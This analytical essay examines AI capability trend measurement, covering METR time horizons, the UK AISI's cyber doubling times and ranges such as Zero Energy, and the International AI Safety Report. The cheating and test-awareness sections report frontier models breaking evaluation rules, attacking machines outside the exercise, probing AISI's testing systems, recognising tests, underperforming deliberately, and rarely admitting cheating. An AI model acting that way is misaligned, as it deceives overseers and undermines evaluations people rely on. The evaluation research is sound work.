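They began with 170 tasks, which took people between one second and 30 hours, and paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and recorded whether it passed. Finally, they fitted a curve for each model:

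probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one. The fitting software finds the horizon and slope that best match the recorded passes and failures. Kwa and colleagues gave less weight to tasks from large families, so that a cluster of similar tasks could not dominate the fit.

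They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which gave a doubling time of 207 days. Repeating the calculation 10,000 times on randomly redrawn families, tasks and attempts gave an uncertainty range of 166 to 240 days. This resampling handles related tasks better than the formula behind most of the Trends Report's error bars. AISI used a version of it for its cyber horizons in May 2026.

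The curve has only two adjustable numbers to describe both easy and hard tasks, which can produce odd results for the strongest models. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher altered the data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve no longer had to slope gently to allow for a few failures on easy tasks. METR's fit also penalized steep slopes until March 2026, and removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

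Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether equal proportional increases in the time a task takes people are equal increases in difficulty. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems, allowing difficulty to rise unevenly with task length, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. On these tasks, moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

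If AISI's cyber tasks behave in the same way, which nobody has shown, some of the growth from under ten minutes to over an hour was easier to achieve than it looks, and the later doublings would represent more progress than the early ones.

### Why estimated human times matter

For its December 2025 chart, AISI relied on experts' estimates of how long its cyber tasks would take people. By May 2026, it had timed people on just over a third of the tasks and still used estimates for the rest. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) likewise reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

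A consistent error in experts' time estimates does not change the trend. If experts estimated every task at twice its true length, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend does change if the error grows with task length. For example, if AISI's experts estimated short tasks correctly but put hour-long tasks at one and a half times their true length, the 13-fold growth behind the eight-month doubling time would shrink to about ninefold, and the doubling time would rise to about nine and a half months.

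METR has some evidence that errors in estimating task length inflate the time horizons of the strongest models. By its estimate, 80% of experts' guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. A single timed attempt can be off by a factor of three. With errors this large, the tasks that look longest are probably the ones most overestimated. A rough correction would cut the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

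METR (2026) argued that such errors hardly affect the long-run doubling time because its tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, but conceded that they could affect judgements about whether progress sped up in 2025. AISI's horizon grew only about 13-fold over the period in its chart, so its trend is more vulnerable to these errors.

Time horizons also depend on whose work is timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A one-hour horizon therefore means one hour for a particular kind of worker. AISI likewise notes that some of its cyber experts would be faster than others.

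### Scaffolds

AISI's improved scaffold scored nearly ten percentage points higher than the old one on cyber tasks and could match the old one's score with about 13% of the tokens. Staff had revised the instructions (for example, by adding known attack patterns), changed the tool the model uses to issue commands, and reorganised the agent to handle longer tasks.

AISI's report describes this experiment inconsistently. According to the main text, the gain was measured on the development set, the tasks staff had used to refine the scaffold. According to the chart's caption, the development set was separate from the tasks used for the comparison. If the main text is right, the scaffold may have been tuned to those tasks, and the gain on new ones could be smaller.

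A basic scaffold lowers every model's score, but its effect on the trend depends on which models' scores it lowers most. On SWE-bench, the gap between scores with basic scaffolds and scores with the best ones widened until late 2024, so tests with basic scaffolds understated the progress of the best agents. Once the gap began to close, those tests overstated that progress. If a tester improves its scaffold over the years without retesting old models, some of the measured progress is also due to the better scaffold, not the models.

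For its cyber horizons in 2026 AISI kept to a simple scaffold on purpose, to keep models comparable over time.

### Limits on the computing budget

AISI also limited how much computing each model could use. In its cyber horizon tests, a model failed a task if it reached 2.5 million tokens. Testers set such caps to keep costs down, and for a long time the caps made little difference to results. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular explained that older models soon stopped improving as their token budgets grew, because they lost track of their work and could not recover from mistakes.

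Newer models make better use of extra tokens. For its July 2026 study, AISI tested frontier models with low to very high token budgets on cyber security, software, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare. About 8% of AISI's own cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed 50 million. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25%. Larger budgets did not help in healthcare. AISI thinks this is because models benefit most where they can check their own work, for instance by running code.

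A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a long time horizon. AISI found the smallest number of tokens with which any model had succeeded on each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and this number rose with the time a person would need. As a rule of thumb, AISI gives thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This is only a rough guide, because these figures rise faster than the relationship AISI fitted, in which doubling the human time at most doubles the tokens.

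With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models had an 80% chance of completing tasks of about two hours. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased that length to about 14 hours. It also made the trend for models released over the previous year about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

A fixed cap lowers recent models' results more than older ones' and so makes progress look too slow, but the size of this bias is less certain than its direction. In May 2026 the longest task in AISI's cyber set took a person 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon probably lies beyond anything AISI tested directly. AISI also used a fit with a penalty, and a penalty had inflated METR's longest horizons, though AISI's may work differently.

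AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports how far each model gets at each budget. It is also looking for the smallest budget that still gives a meaningful result. It would find this by checking whether raising the budget further still lets a model solve harder tasks.

### Tasks that run out

When models solve nearly every task in a set, their scores can hardly rise further, so a chart of success rates flattens even if the models keep improving. By May 2026 this had happened with the longest tasks in AISI's cyber set. Only six tasks took a person eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, even under the token cap. Without the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time.

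Time horizons become unreliable when a model never fails on the longest tasks, because the data do not show where its success would begin to drop. The estimate could then be far too low or too high. AISI's error bars for these two models extended a long way upwards, and AISI said it could not have calculated their horizons at all without the cap. However, the cap also causes the results to understate what the models can do.

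Because there are so few long tasks, a few results can also change the estimate substantially. When METR left out publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because this removed strong results on a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. *How to game the METR plot* similarly objects that METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered in 2025, and that their topics were public, so a developer could tune a model for them, even by accident. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, which makes such tuning harder. It is addressing the shortage of hard tasks by building new ones, including cyber ranges with active defences.

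### Cheating

A model can also pass a test without having the skill. In AISI's cyber tasks, models search a simulated system for a hidden string of characters called a flag, within stated rules. In July 2026 AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had checked sometimes tried to break the rules. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the exercise, or probed the testing software for the answer. CyberScoop listed the five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

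AISI used another language model to read the full record of each run and count the attempts to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If every attempt had succeeded unnoticed, in runs the model would otherwise have failed, its score would have been about 14 points too high, which is more than the gain from AISI's improved scaffold. AISI considers its counts lower bounds because the monitoring model misses some cases.

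In one case, AISI staff had set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and the attempt set off a security alert. AISI said it did no damage but might have worked against a less secure system.

Undetected cheating inflates scores. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, so the frequency of attempts may not steepen the trend. But AISI expects more capable models to find ways of cheating that are harder to detect. If so, cheating would inflate the most recent scores most and make progress look faster than it is.

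AISI says its staff read through test records for all its published capability results, and that to the best of its knowledge no model cheated successfully in them. This is a substantial safeguard, but it depends on people noticing the cheating, and AISI worries that pressure to publish quickly could leave too little time for such checks. The models' own accounts are little help, because models often didn't mention cheating in their reasoning and, when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Hamin and Edelman at CAISI, the US testing body, wrote about the problem in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

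### Models that notice the test

In a few of the 2,700 past runs that the AI Security Institute (AISI) searched, models noticed that they were being tested. Clues that reveal a test can be easy to find. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, into a sealed test environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent named the institute, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed part of its research history.

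A model that held back in tests would make recent capabilities look weaker than they are and make the trend look too flat. In tests of behaviour, a model that noticed it was being tested might act more carefully than usual and so look safer than it is. A few cases in 2,700 would hardly change the averages in the Trends Report, but the effect could grow if newer models get better at recognising tests.

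To catch deliberate underperformance, AISI has tried the monitor already described and also probes, which are small programs trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well on easy and hard tasks alike, but the monitor became less accurate as tasks got harder. On a larger model with a more complicated task, both did worse. AISI suspects that the monitors confuse deliberate failure with honest mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks. Underperformance was also harder to detect when researchers had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they had told it to do badly.

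### Automated graders

Software can check a flag in a cyber task exactly, but not an open-ended answer about a failed experiment. AISI uses AI judges to mark these answers, and they might give higher marks to long, well-organised ones, which language models tend to write. That would exaggerate the models' lead over specialists, and also the trend if newer models write more in that style. A judge that missed unusual but correct solutions would have the opposite effect.

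AISI has not shown whether its judges tend to score too high or too low, though in July 2025 it published a statistical framework for testing their reliability. The laboratory trials of protocols are the best evidence that high scores reflect real capability. The report has no equivalent check for the troubleshooting scores, where AISI reported the models' largest lead over specialists.

Even when a test is scored exactly, the score can hide why a model failed. In AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, staff reviewed 6,390 records of test runs and found, among other problems, refusals to do the task and faults in the tools the model had to use. A simple pass rate counts all of these as failures of skill, which makes models look weaker. If newer models refuse dangerous-looking tasks more often, it also makes progress look slower. To correct for this, someone has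 to read the records.

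## Have the UK trends held up since December 2025?

The cyber figures in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* were out of date within months because models improved faster than the AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated. AISI has not published a second edition or updated most of the report's other figures, and its later posts concentrate on cyber security, so it is hard to tell whether the December 2025 trends in biology, self-replication or emotional use of AI have continued.

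### What came instead of a second edition

The AI Security Institute had promised regular editions of the report, but almost a year later there was no sign of a second one. The institute's list of posts has about 40 entries between February and October 2026, on single models, single questions and organisational news. At least seven report how well models did at hacking tasks. Two are about biology, and neither seems to repeat the comparison with human specialists. One tests whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, and the other whether filtering the training data of open protein models works as a safeguard.

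Posts on single topics come out faster than a yearly report, but they are a worse record of trends. A laboratory tends to write a post when a model does something new, while a regular edition would also have to cover indicators that had barely changed. Someone who read only the posts would probably overestimate how fast AI was improving overall.

Some posts did cover matters missing from the report. In early 2026 AISI published a way to measure how much models help with fraud and cybercrime, for which the report had no indicator. AISI's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 explains the automation of AI research, which AISI had charted in 2025 but not discussed. AI companies now have agents write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. How far this will go is uncertain, according to the primer.

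On the same day, AISI published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), signed by its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI had told readers not to treat the Trends Report as a forecast. The letter is closer to one, although the passages the newspaper quotes contain no date or probability.

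The closest thing to a new instalment is *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at AISI found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

### From eight months to 4.7

The best-known number in the Trends Report was the doubling time of roughly eight months for the length of cyber task that the best models can complete. AISI made that estimate in November 2025. In February 2026 it internally estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, but it didn't publish that figure until May.

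If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. With a doubling time of eight months, it grows 2.8-fold in one year and eightfold in two. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it grows 5.9-fold in one year and about 34-fold in two.

AISI described the change as an acceleration, but it had also revised its estimation method, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

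| | Trends Report | May 2026 post |
|---|---|---|
| Date of estimate | November 2025 | February 2026 |
| Doubling time | About 8 months | 4.7 months |
| Growth per year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Success rate used in the chart | 50% | 80% |
| Start of the trend | Early 2023 | Late 2024 |
| Human times | Experts' estimates | Timed for over a third of tasks, estimated for the rest |

Horizons are shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%, which can look like a step backwards. The Trends Report put the best models at over an hour in mid-2025, while AISI's worked example in May was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, with a horizon of 16 minutes. The two figures are consistent. If success falls with task length as METR's formula assumes, with a slope of 1, a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% has a 15-minute horizon at 80%. The higher success rate cannot explain the faster trend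 either, since AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was eight months at both rates.

The starting date probably matters more. The trend in the Trends Report starts in early 2023, while the newer one starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If the horizon had doubled every 11 months until late 2024 and every 4.7 months from then until mid-2025, a line through the whole period would show a doubling time of about eight months. Both published figures could therefore describe the same history, and some of the "acceleration" may already have been in the data behind AISI's eight-month trend.

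AISI did not publish a February estimate starting from 2023 or a November estimate starting from late 2024, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from new models and how much from the later start date. The extra timing of human experts could have moved the result in either direction. The token cap limits recent models most, so it would make the trend look slower.

Better evidence of a real speed-up came in spring 2026. AISI tested two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both were well above the 4.7-month trend it had fitted before it had their results. Nothing in the method explains the gap. AISI would not say whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it did not publish a new doubling time that included them.

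By a rough calculation, seven months of growth from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would give about 29 minutes on the eight-month trend and about 45 minutes on the 4.7-month trend. In its July study of computing budgets, AISI instead put the strongest models at about two hours under the same token cap. The comparison is loose, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time and the two studies may have fitted their curves differently. The estimates for the newest models are the least certain, since those models almost never failed on the longest tasks.

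The Trends Report called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time, so the later figures do not contradict it. But anyone who planned around eight months would have badly underestimated the pace of progress.

The public numbers have not changed since May. When Burnham gave evidence to MPs on 30 November 2026, press coverage such as ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still cited the eight-month figure and the February revision, adding that the strongest models since then were improving faster. AISI itself seems to have newer expectations. Cyber capabilities exceeded its forecasts in 2026 even though it kept raising them through the year, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. Outsiders cannot check how wrong the forecasts were without seeing them.

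### The cyber ranges

As AISI ran out of short tasks, it relied more on cyber ranges. In December 2025 it concluded that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks, but that conclusion held for less than four months.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. By May, a newer version of the model had finished in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. In AISI's May results, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

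Ten attempts are too few to compare versions of a model precisely. If the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as three successes versus six more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence that it had improved.

Success in a long attack can also rise sharply after a small improvement. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising a model's success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double its completion rate from 30% to 60%. Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, but the completion rate for any long chain still exaggerates changes in the underlying skill, so AISI also charts the average number of steps completed.

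Both ranges were fairly easy compared with real company networks. They simulated small, undefended networks, and the model started with access to them. Models were also getting better at individual hacking tasks. In 2025, it was news when a model completed any of AISI's expert-level tasks. GPT-5.5 later scored 71.4% on them and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to a second-hand summary on gentic.news.

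After April, AISI built a series of harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security authority. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, explains that the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

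Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the design in more detail. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own login system. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and endpoint protection software that looks for suspicious activity on each machine. A model began with no login details, on an attacker's computer connected to the network. Its only instruction was to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research section's main administrator account.

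GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 completed attempts, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be due to chance.

Many headlines cited the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap in AISI's time-horizon tests, so AISI could not have seen this ability in those tests.

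According to Help Net Security, AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the hardened systems, design experiments to test those hypotheses, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in any of its earlier ranges. This behaviour matters more than the success rate, because a model that only repeats known attacks can do little against a network with no known weakness.

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack:

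- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse.
- Nobody was defending the network. It had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an attack and respond.
- Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, was off for technical reasons.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network had no cloud services, real users or neglected old equipment, which makes it unlike most companies' networks, though the last of these would probably have helped an attacker.

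A fault in the range's router also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI acknowledged the models began "from a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore evidence of what these models can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they can get in. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed, so the comparison between the models still holds. AISI plans to test both starting positions separately in the next version.

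The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, also cautioned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range took five months to design, build and secure, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra, which could also solve the range, had come out in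 September.

*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI's statement that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow down. That is true but uninformative, because a test that the newest models pass every time could not reveal a slowdown. Models overcame three successively harder obstacles between April and November, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from that because the ranges have no common scale. The Zero Energy results so far cover only one company's models, although AISI intends to test others.

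### How far behind are open models?

The Trends Report put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI published an estimate of four to seven months. The two estimates measure different things, so they don't show that the gap has narrowed.

The December range combined two estimates from outside data, four months on general benchmarks and eight months on METR's long tasks. The July range came from AISI's own cyber tests, in which two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

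AISI also calculated the two lags in opposite directions. For the Trends Report, it counted forward from each closed model, so it had no complete lag for closed models that no open model had yet matched. Those may turn out to have the longest lags. For the cyber estimate, AISI started from the open models and looked back for closed models of similar ability, which avoids that problem.

The lag can be compared fairly only within the cyber series. It was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's list of posts, so it had narrowed by two or three months. The 2025 range also suggests that the report's lower figure, four months, understated the lag in cyber capabilities.

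A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models can. If the newest closed models are improving faster than that, the same lag means a larger difference in ability. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July also found that this leading open model trailed the best American closed models on cyber tasks.

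These lags give a rough date for the spread of abilities like those in the Zero Energy test. Open models four to seven months behind GPT-6 Astra would reach its level between January and April 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that AISI expects comparable cyber capabilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027. The January to April estimate assumes that a lag measured on short, separate tasks also holds for long attacks. That assumption may well be wrong, since one of AISI's explanations for METR's longer lag was that open models are worse at long tasks.

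### Comparison with METR and Epoch AI

METR's data show a similar pace. AISI calculated from them that the length of software tasks that frontier models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months if Claude Mythos Preview is included. The 4.2-month figure is within the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months that AISI got for its own cyber tasks by leaving out one model at a time. Doubling every 4.2 months amounts to about sevenfold growth a year, compared with 5.9-fold on AISI's tasks.

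METR's earlier results also suggest that the starting date matters. Kwa and colleagues, using data from 2019 onwards, found a doubling time of about seven months. A trend that starts in late 2024 is faster in both METR's and AISI's data, so the speed-up is less likely to be a quirk of AISI's tasks.

But the two series are not fully independent. AISI took its method from METR, both test largely the same companies' models, and hacking and programming draw on related skills. Their agreement is good evidence that models have become much better at long computer tasks with checkable answers, but it is not evidence about laboratory work or persuasion. Both organisations have also run short of tasks long enough for the newest models, so neither can say with confidence how far those models are ahead of the old trend.

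Epoch AI's index is less useful for checking AISI's doubling time, because nobody can convert a rise in its points into months per doubling. But it can show whether progress across many subjects has sped up, which AISI's cyber trend cannot. The index could rise steadily even if hacking ability jumped suddenly.

### The December 2025 statements one by one

In the table, "held" means that later AISI work supports the statement, and "overtaken" means that models have since gone well beyond it. "Not re-measured" means that AISI's posts up to early December 2026 contain no new figure for the same quantity.

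| Statement in December 2025 | Status | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The length of cyber task that models can complete doubles roughly every eight months | Overtaken | 4.7 months in the February 2026 estimate; two later models above that trend |
| The best models complete half of apprentice-level cyber tasks | Overtaken | About 70% even on expert-level tasks in spring 2026, according to a second-hand report |
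| A model has completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time | Overtaken | Same evidence |
| Models struggle with attacks that have several stages | Overtaken | The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy all solved in 2026 |
| Models complete software tasks of over an hour more than 40% of the time | Not re-measured | METR's software horizons have continued to lengthen |
| Models outperform specialists on biology and chemistry questions and on troubleshooting | Not re-measured | Two biology posts in October 2026, on other questions |
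| Novices with AI have 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol | Not re-measured | None |
| AISI can find a universal jailbreak for every system it tests | Held | In February 2026 AISI published an automated way to find them, even for the best-defended systems |
| Defeating the best biological safeguards takes experts over seven hours | Not re-measured | The automated method may make expert hours a less useful measure |
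| Models succeed on over 60% of simplified self-replication tasks | Not re-measured | A separate benchmark tests whether agents can break out of sealed test environments |
| No model has been caught deliberately underperforming unprompted | Not re-measured | AISI has since found other misconduct, including cheating and unsanctioned attacks |
| Larger models are more persuasive | Not re-measured | None |
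| A third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or company | Not re-measured | None |
| New finance connectors let AI systems act more freely | Not re-measured | A wider study of 177,000 agent tools, on a different basis |
| Open models are four to eight months behind closed ones | Not re-measured | Four to seven months on AISI's own cyber tests |
| The gap between open and closed models is narrowing | Held | On cyber tasks, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025 |

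## How does the International AI Safety Report judge progress?

The *International AI Safety Report* collects benchmark scores, competition results, surveys and forecasts that others have published, and decides which general statements this evidence supports. It runs no tests of its own. Like AISI's figures, its figures go out of date as models improve. Their meaning can also shift as they pass from the original study to a chapter and then to a summary, which is less of a problem for AISI.

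### Who decides what goes in

Yoshua Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the report. For the second edition he worked with two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, three chapter leads and a larger writing group. The UK government commissioned the report but left its content to Bengio and the writers. The secretariat, with nine staff from AISI and five from Mila, provided operational support, according to the launch press release on PR Newswire.

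Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to the panel nominated by governments and international bodies, to senior advisers such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to companies and civil society organisations. Eighteen companies reviewed the second edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models it assesses. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate", so reviewers cannot block a passage.

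The International AI Safety Report is less of a consensus document than it looks. Panel members do not endorse any policy, and under its disclaimer the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government that supported the work.

The report also has fewer authors than its publicity suggests. In the introduction to the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team of over 100 independent experts, but their account of the process puts the team at just over 30. The larger number includes the panel, whose members got their places through governments and international bodies, so "independent" describes them less accurately than it does the writers.

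### Which evidence counts

The second edition uses evidence published before December 2025. The first edition, published in January 2025, was finalised in late 2024. Each edition was therefore at least a few weeks out of date when it came out. The second edition's cut-off also excluded AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, although AISI staff were helping to produce both.

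The report's introduction sets no minimum standard for sources, such as peer review. Journals publish slowly, and many of the first results on a new model appear in preprints or the developer's own documents, so a strict rule would exclude much of the recent evidence. Instead, the reference list uses an asterisk to mark sources with a possible conflict of interest. A source gets an asterisk if an AI company published it, or if it is a preprint and at least half of the preprint's authors work for a for-profit AI company.

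The asterisk is useful but coarse. A preprint with a third of its authors at an AI company doesn't get one. Read literally, the rule also excludes a journal article written entirely by company staff. Some central capability claims depend on marked sources. Bengio and colleagues cite one for each of two benchmark results: leading models score over 90% on MMLU (undergraduate-level exam questions) and over 80% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

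The second edition also covers fewer subjects than the first. It is limited to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs. Readers therefore cannot follow those subjects across the two editions.

### The indicators and their sources

The writers use several kinds of indicator. Most come from a few organisations outside government.

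| Indicator | Figure in the reports | Origin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, over 2,500 expert-written questions | Under 5% for models released in early 2024, about 26% by August 2025 | Scale AI, a data company | Many of the official answers may be wrong |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 41% in late 2024, over 60% in 2025 | Epoch AI | Models have seen some of the problems in training |
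| International Mathematical Olympiad | Five of six problems solved in July 2025, a gold-medal score | Google DeepMind and OpenAI systems | Some of the systems were specialised or unreleased |
| Length of software task | Over two hours at 50% success in 2025 | METR | Depends on the success rate chosen |
| Cyber competition | 77% of planted flaws found, 61% repaired | A contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency | Organisers had planted the flaws |
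| Use by programmers | 51% of professionals use AI tools daily | Survey by the website Stack Overflow | Shows use, not ability |
| Computing power for training | Largest runs probably above 10²⁶ operations | Epoch AI | Measures an input to progress |

The caveats in the source studies do not always appear next to the figures. The First Key Update cites a study by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong, to support a general remark that evaluation methods have known shortcomings. It does not mention this estimate where it reports the 26% score, although the sample question beside the scores is from chemistry. Models lose marks for correct answers when the answer key is wrong, so these errors would mostly understate what models know and lower the highest score they could reach.

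In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues credited the mathematics result to general-purpose models. In the second edition, they instead attributed it to reasoning systems "specialised for mathematical problem-solving", one of them an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model. The result still shows how far the technology had come, but it is weaker evidence of what products people could use at the time were capable of.

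The change in how the cyber figure is described matters more. The First Key Update reports that an AI system identified 77% of the *synthetic* vulnerabilities in a contest, meaning flaws that the organisers had put into the code. The executive summary of the second edition says that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", apparently in the same contest. Both descriptions can be true if the organisers planted flaws in real programs. But a contest with planted flaws cannot show what share of the flaws in ordinary software AI can find, because nobody knows how many there are, and a reader of the second description would probably conclude that the share is three-quarters.

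The second edition estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. It puts usage at over half the population in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These adoption figures help a government judge how many people an AI failure could affect. They are weak evidence of what the systems can do, and 47% of respondents in the Stack Overflow survey distrusted the tools.

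### One indicator through three publications

The length of software tasks that AI can complete is probably the most quoted indicator in the series. It could not have appeared in this form in the first edition, which was finalised in late 2024, because METR published the measure in 2025. Later publications estimate where AI stood on it at about that time.

| Publication | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Success rate |
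|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, January 2025 | None on this measure | None | None |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | Over 2 hours | 18 minutes, a year before | 50% |
| Article by the lead authors, October 2025 | Over 2 hours, in August | About 40 minutes, in January | 50% |
| Second edition, summary of developments, February 2026 | About half an hour | Under 10 minutes, a year before | "Reliably" |
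| Second edition, chapter on current capabilities | Just over 2 hours; 25 minutes | None | 50%; 80% |
| Second edition, technical supplement | 2.5 hours; 20–30 minutes | A few seconds, in 2019 | 50%; 80% |
| Launch announcement, February 2026 | "Multiple hours" | None | Not stated |

The chapters of the second edition state the success rates behind the two-hour and half-hour figures, but the summary of developments replaces 80% with "reliably". That word is generous for a system that fails one time in five, and Bengio and colleagues write that 80% is probably too low for unsupervised use in many workplaces. The launch announcement on PR Newswire uses the two-hour figure and omits the success rate. Officials who read only the announcement would have a very different idea of what AI agents could do that month from those who read only the summary.

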